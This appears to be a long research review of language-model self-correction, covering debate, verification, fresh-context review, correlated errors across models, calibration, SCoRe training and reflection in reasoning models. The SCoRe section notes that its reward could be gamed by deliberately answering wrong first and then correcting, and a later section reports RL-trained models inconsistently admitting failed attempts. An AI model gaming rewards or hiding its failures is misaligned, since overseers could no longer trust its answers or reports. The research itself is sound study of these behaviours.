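Huang and colleagues tested a different debate procedure, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 critiqued one another's answers to GSM8K problems. They compared it with self-consistency using the same number of responses.

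| Responses per question | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single response was right 76.7% of the time, so voting and debate both helped. But counting votes worked better than letting the copies read and criticise one another. On these problems, the benefit of debate seems to come from having several attempts.

### Checking facts without seeing the draft

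A model can also check the claims in an answer without looking at the answer itself. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model write a draft, turn its claims into questions, answer them and then revise the draft. For example, a draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. When asked where she was born, the model answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

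In the joint version, the model answers the checking questions with the draft still in its context. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft. A third version adds a step that compares each answer with the draft. The next table gives the results for biographies by Llama 65B. The number of unsupported facts is approximate because it is the product of the two reported columns.

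| Version | Supported facts | Facts per biography | Unsupported facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with comparison step | 71.4% | 12.3 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft removed a little under one unsupported fact per biography. The explicit comparison raised the percentage of supported facts more. All versions also shortened the biographies. By the same calculation, the number of supported facts fell from about 9.3 in the draft to 8.8 in the best version.

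Llama 65B was a base model prompted with examples. It had no assistant's turn, so the chat role cannot explain why hiding the draft helped. The result fits the view that any answer in the context biases the model towards that answer. On a harder list task, also with the draft hidden, 22% of the listed items were right when the checking questions were open, but 19% when they were yes/no questions. This difference fits the same view, because yes/no questions repeat the claim.

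Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that only about 17% of the names in the draft lists were right, while the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. This gap is weaker evidence that the model knew better as it wrote the list, because naming politicians born in Boston is harder than recalling where one named politician was born. The method uses this difference, but it can't help when the model doesn't know the answer to the checking question either.

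### Reviewing in a fresh session

The simplest form of external critique is to copy an answer into a new session and ask the same model to review it. Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Cross-Context Review*. The model produced 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. One error made a calendar function count Saturdays as business days.

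Song compared four kinds of review and planned three runs of each. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two into one score.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | Full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | Full conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
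| Fresh session with the original request | Request and text | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session | Text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. The revised version keeps this claim only for the second review in the same session (p = 0.004). The advantages over a single same-session review (p = 0.26) and a fresh session with the original request (p = 0.057) are not significant.

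Song changed the conclusion for two reasons. The original tests used only the first run, the only one in which the fresh session ranked first. And in one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that these findings were the model's own output, and so excluded the run. Including it would have made all three comparisons significant.

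The reviewer in the fresh session looked at the text once, so the fairest comparison is with one review in the same session, and that difference is only 1.5 points. The clear result is that in the second review, where the model also saw its first review, it reported more problems that matched no planted error. This is good evidence against repeated reviews in one conversation, but weaker evidence on whether the first review should happen in a fresh session.

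Language may also have affected the results, because the model wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its fresh-session reviews in English. It may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared its findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have lowered the English reviews' scores. The errors were also planted, so the experiment does not test how well the model finds mistakes that came from its own reasoning.

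Khullar and colleagues found that a model rated its own code more accurately in a new context, which is better evidence that starting a new context helps.

### Asking a different model

A fresh copy of a model has the same knowledge and gaps as the original. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared such copies with other reviewers by having 21 post-trained models from four families judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family and answers from other families. The nine tests ranged from Sudoku to science questions. Each verifier received only the problem and the proposed answer, so even a model judging its own work did so outside the original conversation.

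In practice, a verifier can serve as a filter: one model keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues therefore measured

gain = precision of the verifier − accuracy of the solver

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 54 of every 70 accepted answers are right, or 77%, and the gain is 17 points. If the verifier accepts 70% of the wrong answers, precision drops to 66% and the gain to 6 points.

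Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Similarity seems to matter apart from family, since models accepted each other's wrong answers more often when their solutions were more alike.

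Post-training increased these differences. In two generations of Qwen models, it made models accept their own wrong answers more often and reduced the gain from self-verification, while verification across model families improved.

Part of this pattern may come from differences between the solvers rather than from leniency towards a model's own work. A solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. When a strong model judges itself, the solver is strong by definition, whereas its cross-family average includes weaker solvers that have more room to improve. A strong model's remaining errors are also on the problems it finds hardest, so it will miss a larger share of them than of a weaker model's slips. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would need to give the same wrong answers to the model that wrote them and to an equally capable model from another family.

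Another reason recent models gain little from a separate check may be that they already check as they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Verification helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than with questions of fact. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check even for someone who could not have solved it, whereas checking a fact usually requires knowing it already.

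### Errors that models share

Another model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, pairs agreed in about 60% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options, pairs agreed in 42% of such cases, compared with 13% for random choices.

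Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. Accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, replacing a weak reviewer with a strong one will give a better reviewer, but one more likely to share the mistakes that the model writing the answer still makes.

Similar training may not explain all of this agreement. Some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also add to the agreement, because two accurate models would choose the same right answer and both be marked wrong.

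Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as right. It underrated stronger models, which got no credit for correctly answering questions the grader got wrong. A reviewer that solves a problem itself and then compares answers would have the same weakness.

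Voting among models does not remove shared errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would be right about 98% of the time.

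This contrasts with GSM8K, where voting among several answers from one model worked well. Voting can correct a chance error, because other attempts usually won't repeat it, but not a misconception that most of the answers share.

### Debate without names

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) mostly found that models in a debate favour a peer's answer over their own, the opposite of what ownership bias suggests. In their debates, copies of one model answered a question, and each copy then saw its own answer and one peer's. When the two differed, they recorded how often the copy adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy).

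They describe a model's belief as a weight α on each possible answer. After reading the two answers, the model adds a weight w to each, and the chance that it gives an answer next is that answer's share of the total. This leads to

conformity − obstinacy = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total weight

The first bracket reflects the model's beliefs about the answers, and the second reflects whose they are. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 2 on each answer, then adds 3 to the peer's and 1 to its own. It will adopt the peer's answer with probability 5/8 and repeat its own with probability 3/8. If it can't tell which answer is its own, it should add the same weight to both and choose each with probability 1/2.

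Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the debates with the labels removed. The labels shifted models towards the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four tests. On medical questions with labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on GSM8K, which mostly kept its own answer, and did so more often when labels identified it.

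The anonymous prompt changed the layout as well as the labels. The standard prompt put the model's own answer first and the peer's last, under a heading about other agents' opinions, while the anonymous prompt listed both together in random order. Some of the apparent deference may therefore be a preference for the last answer or a response to the heading. Both answers were also quoted in the prompt, so the experiment did not test what happens when the model's answer appears in the assistant's own turn, which is a stronger sign of ownership.

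Removing the labels left accuracy largely unchanged. It changes which copy gives way but adds no information about which one is right. Suppose two copies disagree and one is right. If each adopts the other's answer 80% of the time, they mostly swap answers, and on average one is still right afterwards. The same is true if each switches half the time.

### Critique and confidence

A critique may also be useful if it makes the model's confidence more accurate without changing its answer. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways in *CritiCal*. In self-critique, they prompted the model to reconsider its reasoning and stated confidence. In the training method, GPT-4o compared a smaller model's reasoning with a reference solution and wrote a critique of the smaller model's confidence. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller model on these critiques, using 2,000 questions per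 test.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell shows the calibration error (lower is better) followed by the AUROC (higher is better). ComparisonQA questions require a single fact, StrategyQA questions require combining several, and MATH-Perturb contains altered mathematics problems.

| Method | ComparisonQA | StrategyQA | MATH-Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.195 / 0.628 | 0.226 / 0.612 | 0.609 / 0.571 |
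| Self-critique by prompt | 0.238 / 0.630 | 0.238 / 0.603 | 0.610 / 0.578 |
| Training on fixed confidence targets | 0.193 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.629 | 0.611 / 0.562 |
| Training on critiques | 0.194 / 0.630 | 0.179 / 0.644 | 0.588 / 0.593 |

Prompted self-critique made calibration worse on both factual tests and did not improve it in mathematics. Zong and colleagues tested several models over repeated rounds and found slight improvements in mathematics but clear harm on factual questions. Reflection lowered a Llama model's confidence in its answers from round to round but raised a Qwen model's.

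Training on critiques worked better, especially on StrategyQA. But a simpler method achieved about 70% of the reduction in calibration error by training the model to state 80% confidence for its right answers and 20% for its wrong ones. Judging by the accuracy figures, the test set had only about 229 questions, so the difference between the two methods could be chance. In mathematics, the trained model was still almost completely confident. It got 40% of the problems right, so claiming certainty every time would give a calibration error of 0.60, and its actual error was 0.588.

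Zong and colleagues also report that a trained student can surpass its teacher. In mathematics, a small DeepSeek model had a calibration error of 0.405, against 0.521 for GPT-4o. However, it solved 68% of the problems and GPT-4o only 42%, so it had fewer wrong answers to be overconfident about. Its confidence was worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.457 against GPT-4o's 0.695.

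The critiques relied on reference solutions, which gave the model outside information during training, though not when it answered. The benefit of training therefore doesn't show that criticism in itself improves confidence. Zong and colleagues also didn't have models critique answers written by others, so their results cannot show whether doing so would calibrate a model better than self-reflection.

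### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compares judging an external answer before answering with reflecting afterwards while keeping the model, the content and the amount of computation equal. An experimenter could do so by having a model answer 1,000 questions and saving each answer with its visible reasoning. About half of the answers should be right, since a reviewer that rejects everything would look excellent on a set of wrong ones. The same model would then review the saved answers and give a final answer in several arrangements:

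- The saved answer stays in the assistant's turn of its original conversation.
- The same text appears in a user's message in a fresh context, before the model has given any answer there.
- A solution by another model takes its place, with the same final answer and about the same length.
- The model first answers the question again, and then sees the saved answer in a user's message.

Comparing the first two arrangements would answer the practical question. Explaining any difference between them would also require two separate tests, one that changes only the label and one that removes only the reasoning. The third arrangement would show whether authorship matters when the conclusion is the same. Comparing the second with the fourth would show the effect of answering first. A model has no memory outside its context, so that effect can only come from its own answer being there.

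The review request should use the same wording and language in every condition. Each condition, including a majority vote among independent attempts, should also use the same total number of tokens. That total should include the tokens used to generate the saved answer, since leaving them out would give the critic an advantage. Kamoi and colleagues' checklist for such studies requires this kind of comparison and a strong prompt for the first answer.

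The results should report wrong answers corrected separately from right answers abandoned. They should also report the model's verdict on an answer separately from its own final answer, because reading a wrong answer can make the model's solution worse even if it rejects that answer. A thousand questions would be enough to detect a moderate effect. If two arrangements lead to different outcomes on 20% of those questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points.

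Until someone runs such a test, the case for each arrangement rests on experiments that changed several things at once.

| Arrangement | Evidence | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Reflection in the same context | Models from 2023 mostly lost accuracy (Huang and colleagues); one review did about as well as a fresh session (Song) | The request may push models to change right answers; planted errors; reviews in different languages |
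| (b) Same text as a user's | Models corrected far more planted errors, but few of their natural ones (Tsui) | The answer also moves to a different turn; models may lack the knowledge to fix natural errors |
| (b) Same text in a fresh context | Better ratings of a model's own code (Khullar and colleagues); better fact-checks with the draft hidden (Dhuliawala and colleagues) | Label and history change together; checking questions are easier than the original task |
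| (c) Another author's answer, none of its own | Larger gains and fewer false acceptances across model families (Lu and colleagues) | Solvers differ in accuracy and in how obvious their errors are; models share many errors |
| (d) Another answer after its own | Debate helped on trick questions (Liang and colleagues) but lost to voting on word problems (Huang and colleagues); hiding names barely changed accuracy (Choi and colleagues) | The second answer adds information; orders to disagree; number of attempts; order of the answers |

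## Whether a model can learn to reconsider within its own reasoning

Generating text one token at a time does not make persistence unavoidable. Reasoning models still write this way, but they learned their long reasoning through reinforcement learning. Tsui found that their blind spot was small or even negative, and Sinha and colleagues found that thinking protected Qwen3 models from their earlier errors.

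Training has not fully removed models' tendency to persist in their earlier answers, since o1-preview still changed its answer less often when it could see its first one. One reason may be that reconsidering involves several skills. A model working out 17 × 24 might drop a clumsy method before it reaches any number. It might write 398 and then replace it with 408. Or it might finish a solution that ends in 398 and then judge whether that solution is right. Training can improve one of these skills without improving the others.

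Even the studies published in September and October 2026 used models released in 2024 and 2025, so their results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### How a reward for the final answer can favour backtracking

Suppose a model starts with a bad approach in 40% of its attempts and never abandons it, so it answers 60% of questions correctly. If it instead starts again after half of its bad starts, and 60% of those new starts are good, its accuracy rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 72%. Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely, so it favours starting again even if no example showed the model how.

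In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove a version of this for a puzzle similar to Bachmann and Nagarajan's. Several branches lead from a fork, and one ends at the goal. Each branch is a series of stages, and the model can move forwards or backwards. They compare a model trained to imitate the shortest correct paths with one trained on a reward for reaching the goal, minus a penalty for the length of its route.

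The shortest paths contain no dead ends, so the imitating model never learns to retreat from one. On the way back, each stage has a point where several edges lead forwards and only one leads back. With five forward edges, a model that chooses at random has a 1/6 chance of continuing to retreat. With W branches, K stages per branch and L parallel edges per stage, the expected search time grows in proportion to W × Lᴷ for the imitating model and W × K for the other model. For three branches of ten stages with five edges each, these products are about 29 million and 30.

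Wei and Kim also prove that a model can learn to retreat by imitating the reward-trained model's attempts, including the dead ends. This supports the earlier point that the training data matter more than the likelihood loss. But the puzzle never requires the model to notice a mistake, which is the hardest part of self-correction. At a wrong endpoint the model can only move back, and an outside check ends the run when it reaches the goal.

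### Teaching a model to revise a stated answer

A reward for the final answer does not specifically encourage backtracking, because a model can earn the same reward by improving its first approach. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question, then asked it to fix any errors it might have made and answer again, without telling it whether the first answer was right. Ordinary reinforcement learning made both answers more accurate, but the second improved on the first by no more than it had before training. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it.

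Their method, SCoRe, works in two stages. The first trains the second answer while a penalty keeps the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model can earn more only by revising. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one adds a bonus of 2 to the reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2. The total reward is 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but only 2 for two right answers, so a model could increase its reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. That does not seem to have happened in mathematics, where first answers improved.

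The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 mathematics problems. The last two columns are percentages of all problems. Fine-tuning on pairs means training the model to turn its earlier wrong solutions into right ones.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
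| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

On mathematics problems, the original model lost 11.2 points by reconsidering, while the model trained with SCoRe gained 4.4. Nearly all of this 15.6-point improvement came from keeping right answers. The number of right answers changed to wrong ones fell from 79 to 7, while the number of wrong answers corrected rose only from 23 to 29.

After SCoRe training on programming, the share of problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro first got wrong and then right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. Models fine-tuned on pairs repaired 59.8% of another model's programs, almost as many as the 60.6% repaired after SCoRe. But when the models revised their own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points after fine-tuning on pairs and rose by 12.2 points after SCoRe. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that practice on errors from elsewhere may not help a model correct its own.

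Kumar and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for a single answer. Its first answers were right 61.8% of the time and its second answers 59.4%, so a reward can improve a model's answers without teaching it to correct them.

### Recovering before the answer

Reasoning models are good at recovering from a single bad step. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered correct reasoning by nine open models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. The changes included adding a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated problem. The model that wrote the reasoning then continued the altered reasoning eight times.

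In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early changes did more harm than late ones. Recovering from some changes more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" seem to help a model answer correctly. When another model paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, fewer of these expressions followed and accuracy fell. The paraphrase also changed the style in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence that the loss of these expressions caused the drop.

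The test used only problems that all nine models had solved, and most of the text before the bad step was sound. Cheng and colleagues gave models complete wrong solutions to harder problems and found much larger losses. Recovering from one bad step that the model didn't write is probably easier than abandoning a whole line of thought.

Models can also settle on an answer and reverse it without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason in their hidden states instead of in tokens. On 32% of questions, one answer ranked first for at least three steps before another replaced it for good. The new answer was right in 52% of these reversals. An early answer may be harder to reverse once the model has written it down.

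### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models often keep reasoning after they have found an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what this extra reasoning achieves. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and a program checked whether each candidate was right. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 candidates.

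The researchers counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reasoning after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because most first answers were already right and didn't need to change. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that further reasoning corrects. An experiment by Kang and colleagues provides an estimate. They stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer and compared its accuracy at that point with its accuracy after full reasoning. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

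| Test | Stopped at first candidate | Full reasoning | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| Math500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |
| Average | 80.9% | 84.7% | 20% |

Continuing to reason removed about a fifth of the errors on average, and about half on Math500, the easiest test. Stopping early saved 29.9% of the tokens. When a small classifier allowed more reflection on questions that seemed to need it, stopping early saved 24.5% of the tokens and reduced accuracy by 2.9 points.

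Training on reflections did little to improve models' ability to correct wrong answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. They also varied the share of training solutions that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. The chance that a right answer followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no clear trend.

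Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 4.6 points in one with 32 billion, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This is good evidence that the training did little to improve how the models revise stated answers. The results don't separately measure backtracking before the first candidate answer, which counts as part of the first try, so first answers may have improved because the models dropped bad approaches sooner.

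Much of the reflection after a correct step seems to be habit. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify reflections that only confirm earlier text. Its labels matched theirs 80.6% of the time. The reasoning models gave the first word of such reflections, often "Wait", a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. Liu and colleagues therefore blocked the word whenever its probability fell below a threshold. Across five models, this shortened the output by 8.4% to 18.7% with almost no change in accuracy. The models could still start a reflection with another word, or with "Wait" when its probability was high enough, so the result does not show that reflection is unnecessary.

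Changes of approach do not always help either. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used GPT-4o to look for them in more than a million solutions, mostly by small models during reinforcement learning. Changes of approach appeared in 6.31% of solutions and did not become more helpful as training went on. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of solutions with a change of approach and 32.7% of those without one. Comparing solutions to the same problem cuts the gap from 18 points to about 8, so more than half of it arises because models change approach more often on hard problems. The rest may arise because models change approach when an attempt is already going badly.

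Telling the model to reconsider worked better, raising its accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 23% of its wrong answers but also abandoned 23% of its right ones. Accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that was right two-thirds of the time would lose accuracy if it changed its answers at these rates.

### Judging finished work

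Reasoning models have become much better at finding mistakes in solutions they did not write. Von Recum and colleagues asked models to find the first wrong step in solutions to five kinds of problem. GPT-4 found it in 17.1% to 62.3% of cases, depending on the task, and the reasoning model o3 found it in 64.3% to 92.0%. In a closer comparison, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B beat the non-thinking version by 20 to 48 points on three tasks, but by less than a point on multistep arithmetic and on tracking objects.

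In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had Qwen3-8B choose between two of its own answers when they differed: one it favoured partway through its reasoning and the one it gave at the end. The answers were presented without labels and in balanced order. The model chose the later answer in 97.7% of cases on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and in 95.1% on MMLU-Pro.

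When only the earlier answer was right, the model picked it in 0% of cases on MuSR and 6.7% on MMLU-Pro. Always taking the later answer would have given about the same accuracy, so the model's judgement added almost nothing. Shen and Yao attribute this to a preference for longer reasoning. The model may instead have solved the problem again and arrived at its usual answer, which would produce the same results.

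They also compared answers given without reasoning to answers given after full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model gave the same answer after reasoning 26% to 62% of the time, depending on the model and test. But the two answers seem to come from separate requests. If so, the model made the same mistake twice rather than persisting in an answer it had already written. Such repeated mistakes are more likely when a question has few options.

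### Admitting a mistake without being asked

A model can also recognize that an answer is wrong without finding the right one. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) use the term "retraction" for a model's unprompted admission that its answer was wrong. They asked three non-reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do things like name a politician born in New York City. They kept the wrong answers that a model contradicted when asked a separate question, such as where the politician was born. They then put each answer back in the assistant's turn and let the model continue.

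The models failed to retract most of their wrong answers, even though they had the knowledge to reject them. Llama-3.1-8B retracted about a quarter of its wrong answers on these questions and 15% on a second set, about the children of little-known parents. The other two models retracted between 1.5% and 13%.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell right from wrong answers to other trivia questions. They call its score the model's belief. Wrong answers that the model later retracted had low scores, but those it did not retract scored about as high as right ones. So while answering, the model represents many of its errors as correct, rather than detecting them all and failing to retract some.

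They then changed the activations h at the last token of the answer to

h′ = h + αv

where v is the average difference between right and wrong trivia answers, and α sets the strength and direction. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B, along with two other changes. The last column is calculated from the reported figures, given that half of the answers were right.

| Change | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
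|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% |
| Activations moved towards "wrong" | 93% | 87% |
| Activations moved towards "right" | 1% | 0% |
| The word "is" added after the answer | 57% | 12% |
| Fine-tuning on labelled answers | 85% | 24% |

Moving the activations strongly affects whether the model retracts, which is good evidence that this internal state is a cause. But the model then retracts right answers almost as often as wrong ones, so it has become more likely to retract without getting better at recognizing its errors.

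Adding the word "is" after the name helped because Llama-3.1-8B usually stopped there, which left no room for a retraction, but it made no difference on the second set of questions. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers, each followed by a statement that it was or was not correct, worked on both sets. This shows that a model can learn to reject its own errors while it generates text token by token, although the skill carried over less well to other kinds of question.

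Reinforcement learning does not reliably teach models to admit failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, started with a Qwen2.5-1.5B model that had already learned to report failed attempts. They trained it on a number puzzle in 20 separate runs, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

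Even rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic could change the result. With the same data and random seed, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85% depending on how the batches were split. The reward gave no credit for an honest report, so it did nothing to preserve the habit. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts made admissions much more consistent, but models of this size also solved fewer puzzles as a result.

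### Returning to the topic under interference

Models sometimes correct themselves even while interference continues to push them off topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday and mathematical tasks while steering their activations towards an unrelated concept. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began writing about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability.

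Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved in about half of those, or 3.8% of all steered answers. The rate was below 1% in a smaller Llama model and three Gemma models. None of the 7,892 answers produced without steering contained an open restart. The count excludes answers in which the model drifted back without openly restarting.

The researchers looked for the cause in three ways:

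- **Switching off features.** They found 26 features of the model's activations that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these to zero cut successful returns from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not reduce them. The features therefore contribute, but most returns happen without them.
- **Removing the steering.** They gave the off-topic opening to an unsteered copy as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded.
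- **Supplying an on-topic start.** Under steering, text after a natural correction scored 54.5 for relevance. Text that followed an on-topic passage of the same length scored 30.4, and text with no such help 8.7.

The second test matters most for persistence, because the model needed only to read its own off-topic text to correct itself. In the third test, on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that some internal resistance might explain part of the rest. However, they chose episodes in which the model had recovered, which biases the comparison towards the natural corrections.

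Drifting off topic is also easier to notice than a wrong sum, and the model resumed a task it could already do. A final experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction. The model restarted more often the more examples it saw, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.
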